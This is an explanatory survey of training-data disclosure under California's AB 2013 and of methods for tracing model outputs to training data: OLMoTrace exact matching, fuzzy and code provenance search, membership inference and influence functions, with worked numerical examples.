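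A hurried reader could easily misread two of OpenAI's answers about user data. OpenAI answers "No" to whether it trained on users' interactions with "the AI model", and "Yes" to whether it used data from its other products. The "No" seems to mean only that nobody had yet used GPT-6 Astra, because ChatGPT is listed under the "Yes". For commercial licences, the template offers only "Yes" and "No", but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it. In a comment, it describes partnerships that may include access to private archives, but it doesn't name any partners.

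The synthetic data came from earlier models, which makes the origins of the data harder to trace. OpenAI does not specify which version of GPT-5.6 it used. The tracker lists a summary for the Luna version, but none for Sol or Terra.

### The developers' case and the xAI lawsuit

Developers mainly defend disclosing so little by arguing that their choice of data is a trade secret. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, made this argument when it sued California's attorney general in December 2025, days before the state's training data law, AB 2013, took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argues that the law is too vague, that forced disclosure amounts to taking its property, and that compelling it to speak violates the First Amendment.

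California replies that the summaries are factual product information, which the state has more freedom to require, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision as of 28 November, according to Popular AI. The law remains in force for now. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling for either side would leave the main constitutional questions open.

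California defends its law by stressing that a high-level description of the training data is enough. That argument makes the law easier to uphold but less useful to illustrators looking for a particular drawing in the data.

The trade-secret argument is strongest for mixture weights and for obscure sources that a developer found and cleaned at its own expense, because a rival could copy those choices cheaply. It is weak for very large websites that any competitor would think of crawling. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a campaign group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over material it obtained from other people. This objection has limited force, since a selection of documents can be valuable even if every document in it is public.

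Small teams can reasonably worry about the cost of disclosure, especially for old datasets whose origins nobody recorded, and AB 2013 makes no exception for small companies. But Apertus and Pleias produced better training data summaries than OpenAI or Google with far less money. A company that kept its crawl logs should also be able to name the largest crawled domains at little cost, because a crawler needs the address of every page it fetches.

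A developer could also object on security grounds, because someone who knows which sites a company will crawl next, and when, could plant text there to influence a future model. This is a reason to withhold crawl schedules and perhaps the names of some minor domains, but it hardly applies to the biggest sites, which an attacker would guess anyway.

Developers also have a reason to withhold this information that does little for the public. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that copyright lawsuits have rewarded companies for keeping quiet about their data. A list of domains would help authors exercise their rights, one purpose of the EU rule, so it would also help them sue.

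### Contents and the choices behind them

Orr argues more broadly that even a detailed list of contents would not make developers accountable. A list shows what is in a dataset, but not why someone put it there or what the alternatives were. For example, a crawler needs rules for which pages to fetch first and how to discover new ones. Orr cites research showing that such rules can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Developers do not disclose the rules their crawlers use. Documentation written afterwards also tends to present a series of improvised decisions as an orderly procedure, so readers cannot see that anyone could have decided differently.

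Records of why text was left out matter most to people whose writing is missing. Suppose a model handles Kashubian, a minority language in Poland, badly. A complete list of domains could show that the training data contain few Kashubian pages. It could not show whether the crawler missed other pages, a filter removed them as misspelt Polish, or someone decided that the language was not worth the effort. Each cause needs a different remedy, and only the last is a deliberate decision that speakers could contest.

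Orr's argument is less relevant to the illustrator, who mainly wants to know whether her drawings were in the data and can object without knowing why they were included. Current disclosures don't let her find out whether they were. Lists of contents and records of decisions are also more useful together. If a developer publishes its filtering code and a sample of the pages it rejected, outsiders can work out what the filter did and then ask why. A dated note written at the time of the decision, listing the options the team considered, would take little effort and would be more credible than a justification written after a complaint.

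### Checking a disclosure

These questions should separate a useful disclosure from a formality:

1. Can a reader reach it from the model's own page, and does it identify the exact model version?
2. Could an outsider obtain the same data, or at least look for a work in them, from the names, links and versions given? "Common Crawl" without a date fails this test.
3. Does it cover post-training, synthetic data and human labelling as well as web pages, with amounts for each source?
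4. Does the developer state what it did ("we removed") or only what it might do ("measures may include")?
5. Does it mark a question that does not apply as such, or leave readers to guess what a blank means?
6. Do the dates and ticked boxes agree with each other, and with what the developer has told other governments?
7. Does it describe what the developer filtered out, and give the reasons for the main choices?
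8. Can a rights holder ask about a particular work or web address, and does the developer commit to answering by a certain date?
9. Can anyone outside the company check the claims against the data? If not, even a full set of good answers rests on the developer's word.

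## Finding training text that matches an output

OLMoTrace takes seconds to search an Olmo model's training data for the words of an answer. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that data covers every stage of training and totals 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

### From an answer to a list of documents

Liu and colleagues divide OLMoTrace's work into five steps. The software first finds the maximal matching spans, which are stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data and do not lie inside a longer matching stretch. A span cannot run past the end of a sentence or line, or start or stop partway through a word. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in their tests, has 105,111 possible spans. Comparing each one with the whole corpus would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses a special index.

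Next, the software discards most of the spans, because phrases like "one of the most" occur everywhere. For a span $s$ made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, it calculates the span unigram probability

$$P(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(t_i),$$

where $p(t)$ is the share of all training tokens that are $t$. Long spans and spans with rare tokens have low values. Suppose the four tokens of "one of the most" have frequencies of 0.002, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.001. Their product is $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$. A phrase of only three tokens, each making up one in 100,000 of the corpus, gets $10^{-15}$ and so ranks ahead of it. OLMoTrace keeps the $K$ spans with the lowest values, where $K = \lceil 0.05 \times L \rceil$ for an answer of $L$ tokens. For 458 tokens, 5% is 22.9, which rounds up to 23 spans. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans, but the documents they found this way were less relevant.

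For each remaining span, the software fetches up to ten documents that contain it, choosing ten at random if there are more, so the 23 spans can produce up to 230 snippets. The software then merges overlapping spans into one highlight and snippets from the same document into one entry.

Finally, it ranks the documents by BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer together as the query. If an answer about the Space Needle contains "opened in April", a page about a swimming pool that opened in April may match, but it will rank low because it shares few other rare words with the conversation.

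### Finding the longest match in one lookup

The index comes from infini-gram, a search engine for very large collections of text (Liu, Min and colleagues, *Infini-gram*, 2024). Infini-gram uses a suffix array, which lists every position in a corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For a corpus containing only "the tower was built for the fair", the order is as follows.

| Row | Starts at word | Text from there to the end |
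|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | built for the fair |
| 2 | 7 | fair |
| 3 | 5 | for the fair |
| 4 | 6 | the fair |
| 5 | 1 | the tower was built for the fair |
| 6 | 2 | tower was built for the fair |
| 7 | 3 | was built for the fair |

Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. "The" begins rows 4 and 5, so it occurs twice. To count a phrase, the software needs only the first and last rows that begin with it, and it can find them by repeatedly halving the list. About 40 halvings are enough for trillions of tokens. (The real index sorts token numbers instead of letters, but the principle is the same.)

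Suppose a model writes "the tower was built in 1962". OLMoTrace looks up the whole phrase. The corpus does not contain it, but the search ends where it would belong, between rows 5 and 6, because "in" comes after "for". Row 5 shares its first four words and row 6 shares none, so the longest match starting at the first word is "the tower was built". Rows that begin with the same words sit together, so no row further away can share more. OLMoTrace therefore has to check only the two neighbouring rows, instead of searching for longer and longer phrases until one fails.

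The software does the same from every other word of the answer, in parallel. Starting from "tower", it finds "tower was built", but drops this match because it ends at the same word as the previous one and so lies inside it. At seven bytes per token, the index for 4.6 trillion tokens takes up about 32 terabytes, and disk speed limits how fast the search runs. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the spans and fetching the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer.

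### What the matches are worth

Liu and colleagues had a human expert rate the relevance of the top five documents for each conversation from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a page on heart attack symptoms would get 0, a page on cancer in general 1, one on side effects of breast cancer treatment 2, and one on a symptom of breast cancer 3. The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five 1.43. They then improved the settings using GPT-4o as the judge, which rated slightly more strictly than the expert. With the final settings, the first document averaged 1.82 and the top five 1.50, and 55% of the top five scored at least 2. A user who opens all five can expect about two to be too general or off topic.

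These ratings concern only the topic, so the warning against treating matches as causes or citations still applies. One of Liu and colleagues' examples shows why a match is weak evidence of a cause. An Olmo model solving a competition problem wrote a line of algebra showing that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and OLMoTrace found the same line in the post-training data. The model may have learned the line there, but anyone who applies the standard formula correctly would get the same line, so the match doesn't show whether the model remembered it or calculated it.

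Most matches are also short. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, rebuilt OLMoTrace's matching procedure, because the original code was not fully public, and ran it on three open models. The longest match in each output averaged 13 to 18 tokens when the prompt was an ordinary sentence that did not occur in the training data, and 25 to 32 when it was the opening of a training document. At most 0.03% of the outputs prompted by ordinary sentences were at least 50 tokens long and occurred in full in a training document.

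With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much training text as they did when given the opening of a document, but most of it was software licences, code and templates. These models had not been trained as assistants, so the figures for a chatbot may differ. Still, OLMoTrace will probably highlight mostly phrases in a normal answer, and unrelated pages can easily share a phrase.

### Reworded text and renamed code

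Exact matching fails when the output and the training text are worded differently. "Seattle put up its tower in time for the world's fair of 1962" gives much the same information as the Olmo model's sentence about the Space Needle, but the longest run of words they share is "for the".

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that finds matches even when words have been changed, added or left out. The tool represents words as vectors, with similar vectors for words used in similar ways. It builds possible variants of the query one word at a time and drops any that never occur in the corpus, which keeps their number manageable. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds. An exact search of the same corpus for "olympics gold medalist" finds 838 occurrences but misses the 95,816 occurrences of "olympic gold medalist".

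A search that allows different wording can also return text that states different facts. SoftMatcha 2 rated "olympics silver medalist" as closer to the query than "olympic gold medallist", although only the second means the same thing. It also cannot match "U.S." with "United States", because it compares single words. On a test of paraphrase detection, it scored 84.3, against 65.5 for infini-gram. But BM25, an ordinary keyword search that ignores word order, scored 82.8, which is most of the same improvement.

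Code presents a similar problem, because a model can copy a function but rename its variables to suit the user's project. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) simulated this by cutting fragments out of real code and replacing some of the repeated names with random characters. They searched for each fragment's original among 100,000 snippets. The table gives each method's mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the original always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

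| Fragment length in tokens | OLMoTrace's method | Hybrid search |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 99.3 |

Every renamed variable in a code fragment interrupts an exact match. A fragment of 60 tokens contains names in about 16 places, so renaming can leave only short matching pieces that many files share. Gurioli and colleagues designed a hybrid search that first uses a neural network to turn the fragment into a vector and fetches the 100 snippets with the closest vectors. It then strips out spaces and comments, converts every run of five characters into a number, and keeps the smallest number in each group of four neighbours as a fingerprint. Finally, it ranks the snippets by the proportion of fingerprints they share with the fragment, highest first. Renaming a variable changes only the fingerprints around it.

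The table probably overstates the difference, because half the fragments in the hybrid search's test were unchanged, while OLMoTrace's scores seem to come only from altered ones. But this is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points. When Gurioli and colleagues raised the chance of replacing each repeated name from 10% to 60%, the hybrid search's average score fell by only four points. A bigger limitation is that they used fragments of existing files instead of model-written code. They also left out code with added or rewritten statements, since it might not have a single source.

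The snippets came from The Stack v2, an open dataset that links each file to its repository and lists any licences detected in it. A programmer who finds the original file can therefore see whose code it is and on what terms others may use it.

### Looking for the document that supplied a fact

Someone checking a fact needs a document that contains it, whatever the wording. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested how well software can find that document. Because real facts usually appear on too many pages for anyone to tell which one a model learned from, the researchers had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and other things that do not exist. They then trained nine open-weight models further on these articles, asked those models short questions about the articles, and had different methods rank the possible sources of each answer.

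They also created decoys, which they call anti-documents. A decoy keeps an article's subject and style and much of its wording, but omits or changes the facts needed to answer the questions. If an article gives the opening date of an imaginary bridge, its decoy might describe the same bridge without the date. A method that only recognises the topic would rank the decoy highly.

Li and colleagues trained a ranking model on answers with known sources to rank the true source above decoys and other similar documents. They tested it on answers about other articles, and counted a success if the true article or a faithful rewording was in the top ten. It succeeded 52.2% of the time on average, compared with 37.3% for the best of eleven standard search methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question. A second new method combined text search with measurements of the language model's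 internal activity, and succeeded 42.3% of the time. It used examples with known sources only to tune its settings.

The ranking model did much better on plain questions (77.2%, against 55.7% for the best standard method) than on indirect ones (17.7% against 12.0%). Even these results would be hard to reproduce on real training data, because ten guesses are much less likely to include the right source among three billion documents than among a few thousand articles. A developer would also rarely have examples with known sources to train the ranking model on.

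The test also measures whether a document supports an answer, not whether it influenced the answer. The models seem to have trained on the decoys too, so a decoy could have influenced an answer and still count as a wrong result. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank does not prove that a document caused the answer.

### When the training data are secret

All of these searches require the training data or an index of them. An author who suspects that a closed model was trained on her book can only test the model itself. One such test is membership inference. Training lowers a model's loss on its training text, so if the loss on her sentences is unusually low, the model may have been trained on them.

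Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, checked this idea on open models, using infini-gram to count how often each sentence occurs in their training data. A test's score is the chance that it ranks a random training sentence above a random sentence from outside the data, so guessing scores 0.5. A test based on a small Olmo model's loss scored only 0.60 on ordinary sentences from six novels. It scored 0.83 on twelve famous lines, half of which occurred more than about 1,200 times. But people widely quote and discuss famous lines, so the test could not separate the effect of having seen the exact sentence from the effect of its fame.

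Many tests of whether a sentence was in the training data compare it with a copy in which one word has been changed, which can give misleading results. Nik Khah found that models gave the original a higher probability by about the same margin whether it had occurred once or a hundred times, apparently because the author's word was the better choice. The largest models in the study had 13 billion parameters, and larger ones may memorize ordinary sentences better.

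*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a more accurate test would not prove the author's case. She would have to show that the test rarely gives a positive result for a model that was not trained on her book, and measuring this would require training the same model again without it. Comparing the book with a made-up alternative does not solve the problem. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, and the other option was Leo Osborne. A model that was never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews and fan pages. For the same reason, a chatbot that can summarise a book may have been trained only on text about it.

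Zhang and colleagues accept a stronger kind of evidence, which an author has to prepare before publishing. She picks a string at random from $N$ possible strings and hides it in her web page. Later, she ranks all $N$ strings by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the hidden string, the chance that it ranks among the $k$ lowest is at most $k/N$, or 1% for the lowest 10 out of 1,000. The string must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes planted signals that steer a model towards particular topics. It reports that they remain detectable after the whole document has been run through a paraphraser, with a score above 0.86 on the same scale as Nik Khah's. Neither method helps with a book that is already widely available online.

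For such a book, the best evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces almost exactly, because this is very unlikely to happen by chance. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering such passages from four commercial models. A passage like this can show that the text was in the training data, but not which copy the developer used. If the author extracts nothing, she learns little, because a model can be trained on a book without memorising it, and a commercial model's safeguards may block text it has memorised.

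## Estimating which training examples influenced an output

A search of the training data can show an author that it contains her sentence, but not whether the sentence influenced the output. Influence methods try to estimate this without retraining the model. They require the weights and the training data, so only the developer can use them unless the model is fully open, like Olmo.

### The leave-one-out effect

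Let $q$ be the query, meaning the output whose origin someone wants to know, and $L(\theta, q)$ the loss on it for a model with weights $\theta$. If $\theta^*$ are the weights of the finished model and $\theta^*_{-z}$ the weights after training without example $z$, the leave-one-out effect of $z$ is

$$\text{LOO}(z, q) = L(\theta^*_{-z}, q) - L(\theta^*, q).$$

A positive value means that the output is less likely without $z$, so $z$ helped to produce it.

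Each example needs its own training run, so scoring all of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct's training documents this way would take 3.2 billion more runs.

### Deriving the influence function

Statisticians developed the influence function in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to machine learning in 2017. It estimates what would happen if one example had slightly less weight in training, then extrapolates to removing the example.

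The calculation uses a gradient and a Hessian. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta, z)$ is a list with one number per weight, which gives how steeply the loss on $z$ rises as that weight increases. The Hessian $H$ is a square table with a row and a column for every weight. Its entries give how fast each of these slopes changes as the weights move, averaged over the training data, so it describes how sharply the training loss curves. The same push moves the weights much farther where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves sharply.

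Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the estimate roughly as follows:

1. Give $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ in training, so that the weights minimise $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(\theta, z_i) + \varepsilon L(\theta, z)$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the finished model. Setting $\varepsilon = -\frac{1}{n}$ cancels the share that $z$ already had, which removes it.
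2. At the lowest point of this total loss, all the slopes are zero.
3. If $\varepsilon$ changes slightly, $z$ pushes on the weights in proportion to its gradient. The weights move until the curvature of the training loss balances the push, so $H \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla L(\theta^*, z)$, and therefore $\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(\theta^*, z)$.
4. Multiplying this movement by the query's gradient gives the change in the query loss per unit of $\varepsilon$. Multiplying again by $-\frac{1}{n}$ gives the estimate for removal:

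$$\text{LOO}(z, q) \approx \frac{1}{n} \nabla L(\theta^*, q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(\theta^*, z).$$

An example gets a high score if training on it and training on the query would change the weights in similar ways, especially in directions that the rest of the data constrain only weakly.

### A case small enough to check

Suppose a model has a single weight, $\theta$, which is its guess at a number. The training data are 2, 4 and 9, and the loss is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. Training sets $\theta$ to the mean, 5. For a query of 6, the loss is 0.5. Without the 9, $\theta$ would be 3 and the query loss would be 4.5, so the leave-one-out effect of the 9 is 4.

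The gradient for any number $z$ is $\theta - z$, which is $-4$ for the 9 and $-1$ for the query. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient rises by 1 when $\theta$ rises by 1. The estimate is therefore $\frac{1}{3} \times (-1) \times (-4) = 1.33$.

| Number removed | New mean | True change in query loss | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | −0.375 | −1 |
| 4 | 5.5 | −0.375 | −0.33 |
| 9 | 3 | +4 | +1.33 |

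The estimate gets every sign right and identifies the 9 as the main support for the query. But it gives only a third of the 9's true effect, and it makes the 2 look three times as harmful as the 4, although removing either has the same effect. The estimate for the 9 is too small because it moves the mean from 5 to 3.67 instead of 3, and because it uses the slope of the query loss at 5, although the loss gets steeper further from 6.

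Both errors shrink when each example has less influence. With 100 copies of each number, the mean is still 5, but removing one 9 raises the query loss by only about 0.0135, close to the estimate of 0.0133. Removing all hundred 9s still raises the loss by 4, but their separate estimates add up to only 1.33. The method is therefore least accurate when someone adds up the scores of everything an author wrote, including copies.

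### What the approximations keep and lose

For a model with seven billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries, so practical methods replace it with a smaller approximation. Most also shorten each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves how closely any two gradients align. The developer can then store one shortened gradient per training example and reuse it for every query.

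| Method | Keeps | Costs | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim | The direction in which each example pushes the weights | One shortened gradient per example | All curvature |
| TrackStar | A rough measure of curvature, taken from how the shortened gradients overlap | An extra pass over the training data | Detail lost in shortening; overlaps track the true curvature only loosely |
| K-FAC | Curvature within each layer | An extra pass, with larger tables to fit | Interactions between layers, and some within them |
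| TRAK | A straight-line version of the model, averaged over several trained models | Training those models, and gradients from each | Whatever the straight line misses, and small scores, which it sets to zero |

TrackStar, the influence method Chang and colleagues used, gives less weight to directions that most queries share, because these would otherwise dominate every ranking.

A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have 256 trillion entries. K-FAC approximates this with two tables of 16 million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the error signals at its outputs. The approximation is accurate only to the extent that the inputs and error signals vary independently. A variant called EK-FAC makes another pass over the data to correct the result, but Sindlinger and colleagues found that the correction barely changed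 the rankings.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the model with a linear approximation around its final weights. This turns the problem into logistic regression, a simple statistical model with a well-tested formula for estimating the effect of leaving out one example. TRAK compresses the gradients, applies the formula, and averages the results over models trained on random subsets of the data. Training that many models is practical when they are small, but not for a large language model. In the paper's image tests, however, saved checkpoints from a few runs worked nearly as well as a hundred separate models.

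### Software, and the cost at full size

Running these methods on a large model takes specialised software. In *dattri-LLM* (September 2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe a library that stores each layer's gradient either whole or as two thinner matrices whose product is the gradient, whichever takes less computation. It can also collect gradients from an existing training run without changes to the training code. They compared it with three other libraries on Alibaba's Qwen models, using four Nvidia H200 processors. The table shows how many 512-token training sequences each library scored per second with K-FAC.

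| Library | 3B | 7B | 32B | 110B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | 120 | 92.2 | 16.8 | 5.9 |
| LogIX | 31.5 | 32.6 | 9.7 | did not run |
| Bergson | 1.2 | 0.8 | did not run | did not run |
| Kronfluence | 1.3 | did not run | did not run | did not run |

Bergson and Kronfluence used full-size curvature tables in this test, while the other two used shortened ones, so part of the gap comes from their rougher calculations.

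At 92 sequences per second, four processors would need about four years to go through 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's pretraining data. A thousand processors would need about six days if speed rose in proportion to their number. A large developer could afford that many, but an author could not. With these settings, storing the 7B model's shortened gradients at two bytes per number takes about 1.6 megabytes per sequence, or roughly 19 petabytes for the whole corpus. OLMoTrace's index needs 32 terabytes for a corpus of similar size. A developer that did not store the gradients would have to recalculate them for each new batch of questions.

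To test accuracy, Liu, Zhou and colleagues also trained three existing models a little further on 512 short sequences, then repeated that training 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. For each query, they compared the order of the estimated and true effects, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On Olmo 3 7B, EK-FAC scored 0.40 and TrackStar 0.37. AdamW-influence, which follows each example's effect through all the later updates, scored 0.63, but it needs records saved during training. These conditions favoured the methods, because the extra training lasted only 16 updates and every repeat used the same data order and random choices. Estimates for a full pretraining run would probably be worse.

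### Asking the question in reverse

The influence formula gives the same number if the training example and the output swap places. So one can estimate each training example's influence on an output from how training on that output would change the model's loss on the example.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, make two copies of the model and train each for ten small steps, one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely. During this training, they limit changes to the weights that matter most for the training data as a whole. They then measure the loss of every training passage under both copies and rank the passages by the size of the difference. The ranking doesn't require a gradient for each passage, but both copies must be run on the entire training set for every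 new output.

In the small example, the two copies might have means of 5.1 and 4.9. Their losses differ by 0.8 on the 9, 0.6 on the 2 and 0.2 on the 4. These differences are proportional to the sizes of the influence estimates but lack their signs, so the 2 ranks second even though it pulls the model away from 6. A list made this way can mix texts that encouraged an output with texts that discouraged it.

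Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on two small models. They used Chang and colleagues' test of one extra training step, but counted both increases and decreases in the output's probability. For a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, the new method's top ten passages changed the probability by 78%, compared with 57% for BM25 and 9% for TrackStar. BM25 did better when they used only the top passage. For a model trained on literary texts, the new method reached 355%, but ten random passages already changed the probability by 50%, so small differences on that corpus mean little. Retraining the literary model without the new method's top passages raised the loss on the outputs more than removing the passages other methods chose. This is better evidence, but it covers only four outputs.

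### Testing the scores on filtered corpora

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test of whether the highest-scoring text contains what the model needed to learn. They chose something a model could plausibly learn from identifiable sentences, such as a grammatical pattern, and used a parser to find the sentences with that pattern in a corpus of openly licensed English. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences. The models used the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and the corpora ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

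They then gave both models pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", of which only the first is acceptable. If the full model preferred the acceptable sentence and the filtered model did not, the removed sentences had probably taught the difference. For those pairs, the researchers ranked about five million training sentences by their influence on the acceptable sentence minus their influence on the unacceptable one. They then counted how many of the top ten contained the pattern.

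They treated facts in much the same way. To remove the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both names. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one, if that name was not too common. Because the first corpus contained few of the facts in their test, they also trained models on Wikipedia. The table gives the results for the largest models.

| What the model had to learn | Accuracy, full / filtered | Top ten with the pattern or fact, best influence method | BM25 |
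|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98% / 91% | 86% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 59% / 45% | Up to 51% | About the same |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86% / 54% | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75% / 50% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 19% / 15% | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 21% / 17% | 26% | Lower |

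K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar on facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest.

The best result, 86%, is for a pattern that the filtered model mostly still knew, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences. This result is therefore based on a small share of the test pairs. The results for facts are also based on few cases, because the full model knew only 52 facts in the first corpus and 261 in Wikipedia that the filtered model did not.

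BM25's scores partly reflect the design of the test. One pair of sentences differs only in "himself" and "herself", so a keyword search always finds sentences with "himself". For facts, subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves BM25 searching for little more than "France". BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone. The test therefore doesn't contradict Chang and colleagues, who found BM25 much better at finding passages that state a fact.

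Users rarely have a wrong version of an answer to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked about as well as subtracting for facts and for two of the grammatical patterns, but not for "himself" or "anymore".

Some of the apparent misses may be real influences, because a model can learn from indirect evidence. Others look like side effects of the method. In the Wikipedia test, 22% of the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers scaled all gradients to the same length so that a few very large ones would not dominate, which gives a single name in a short text a lot of weight. Still, at most three or four of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned both halves of it.

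### Why the sentence that states a fact can score low

Part of the difficulty with facts may come from how these methods score a document. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that if a model gives a token probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1 - p$:

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1 - p)\, \nabla\!\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

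A fully trained model that has learned a fact well may give the crucial word in a training document a probability of 0.99, which shrinks that word's contribution to a hundredth. The document's score is also an average over all its tokens, most of which are unrelated to the fact.

To test this, Yu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented rules and functions, so they knew which documents had taught each one. With the usual loss, one such document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 for a question about its own rule. With negative log-odds, the loss on the right of the equation, it ranked 12th. Using this loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

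These questions had one-token answers, and BM25 also did well on them, so they are easier than most questions about a chatbot's answer. The original methods were also easy to disrupt. When the researchers added documents that were worded like the questions about functions but were about a different function, TRAK found almost none of the right documents.

### Broken assumptions and random seeds

The derivation of the influence function assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss has many low points, developers usually stop training before reaching one, and in some directions the loss is flat or curves downwards, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse. Researchers address this with damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal.

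Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how far each departure from the theory separates the estimate from real retraining. They found three main causes:

- Retraining starts from fresh random weights, whereas the estimate describes a small move from the finished ones.
- Damping holds the weights close to where they are.
- If the original training stopped early, the retrained model may also differ because it trained for longer.

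Errors from the straight-line extrapolation and from the numerical methods were at least ten times smaller for most networks. So the estimates were fairly accurate answers to a different question: how would the finished model change if something pushed it away from one example while its other predictions stayed as close as possible to what they were? In symbols, the new weights minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(\theta, \theta^*) + \varepsilon L(\theta, z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^* \rVert^2,$$

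where $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on example $i$ has moved, and $\varepsilon$ is negative for removal. Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, adopted this reading when they applied influence functions to large language models. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, likewise treat influence as the finished model's response to extra weight on a sentence, and do not use it to predict retraining directly.

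The score does not describe how a model trained from scratch without an author's book would differ, so a contract that pays her for that difference cannot rely on it. The score is better suited to debugging, such as finding mislabelled examples that contribute to a model's errors.

Even real retraining gives an uncertain answer, because training is partly random. The random seed sets the starting weights and often the order of the data, so two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models. Suppose the loss on a query varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and leaving out a document changes it by 0.001. For that effect to be twice its standard error, a developer would need about 3,200 runs with the document and 3,200 without. Park and colleagues average over several models because differences caused by the seed can't be attributed to any training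 example. Sindlinger and colleagues had the resources for only one seed, so some of the differences between their patterns may be due to chance.

### Checking an influence claim

The most direct way to check a claim of influence is to remove the top-ranked documents, retrain with several seeds, and compare the results with those of two baselines that remove the same number of documents, one choosing them at random and the other by BM25.

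Park and colleagues ran a version of this on a small language model trained on short texts, each labelled with the facts it states. BM25 was much better than TRAK at finding the texts that stated a given fact. But removing the texts TRAK selected cut the model's accuracy on those facts by 34%, compared with 10% for the texts BM25 selected and 12% for the texts labelled as stating the facts. TRAK had found texts that affected the model's accuracy but that a search for supporting passages would have missed.

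The size of the effect depends heavily on the version of the method, so a good result for one version is weak evidence for another. When Yu and colleagues adapted this test, removing the training examples that standard TRAK selected lowered accuracy by only 8%, but by 40% once they switched to negative log-odds. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46% when they also counted only the top tokens.

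Removing the top documents tests only the top of a ranking. To test the rest, Park and colleagues used the linear datamodeling score. They trained models on 100 random halves of the data, with five models per half to average out chance. For each half, they predicted the output by adding up the scores of the examples it contained. They then compared the order of the halves by predicted output with their order by actual output. The retraining takes a lot of compute, but others can reuse the results. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) tests a new method on 100 retraining results for GPT-2 published by an earlier project.

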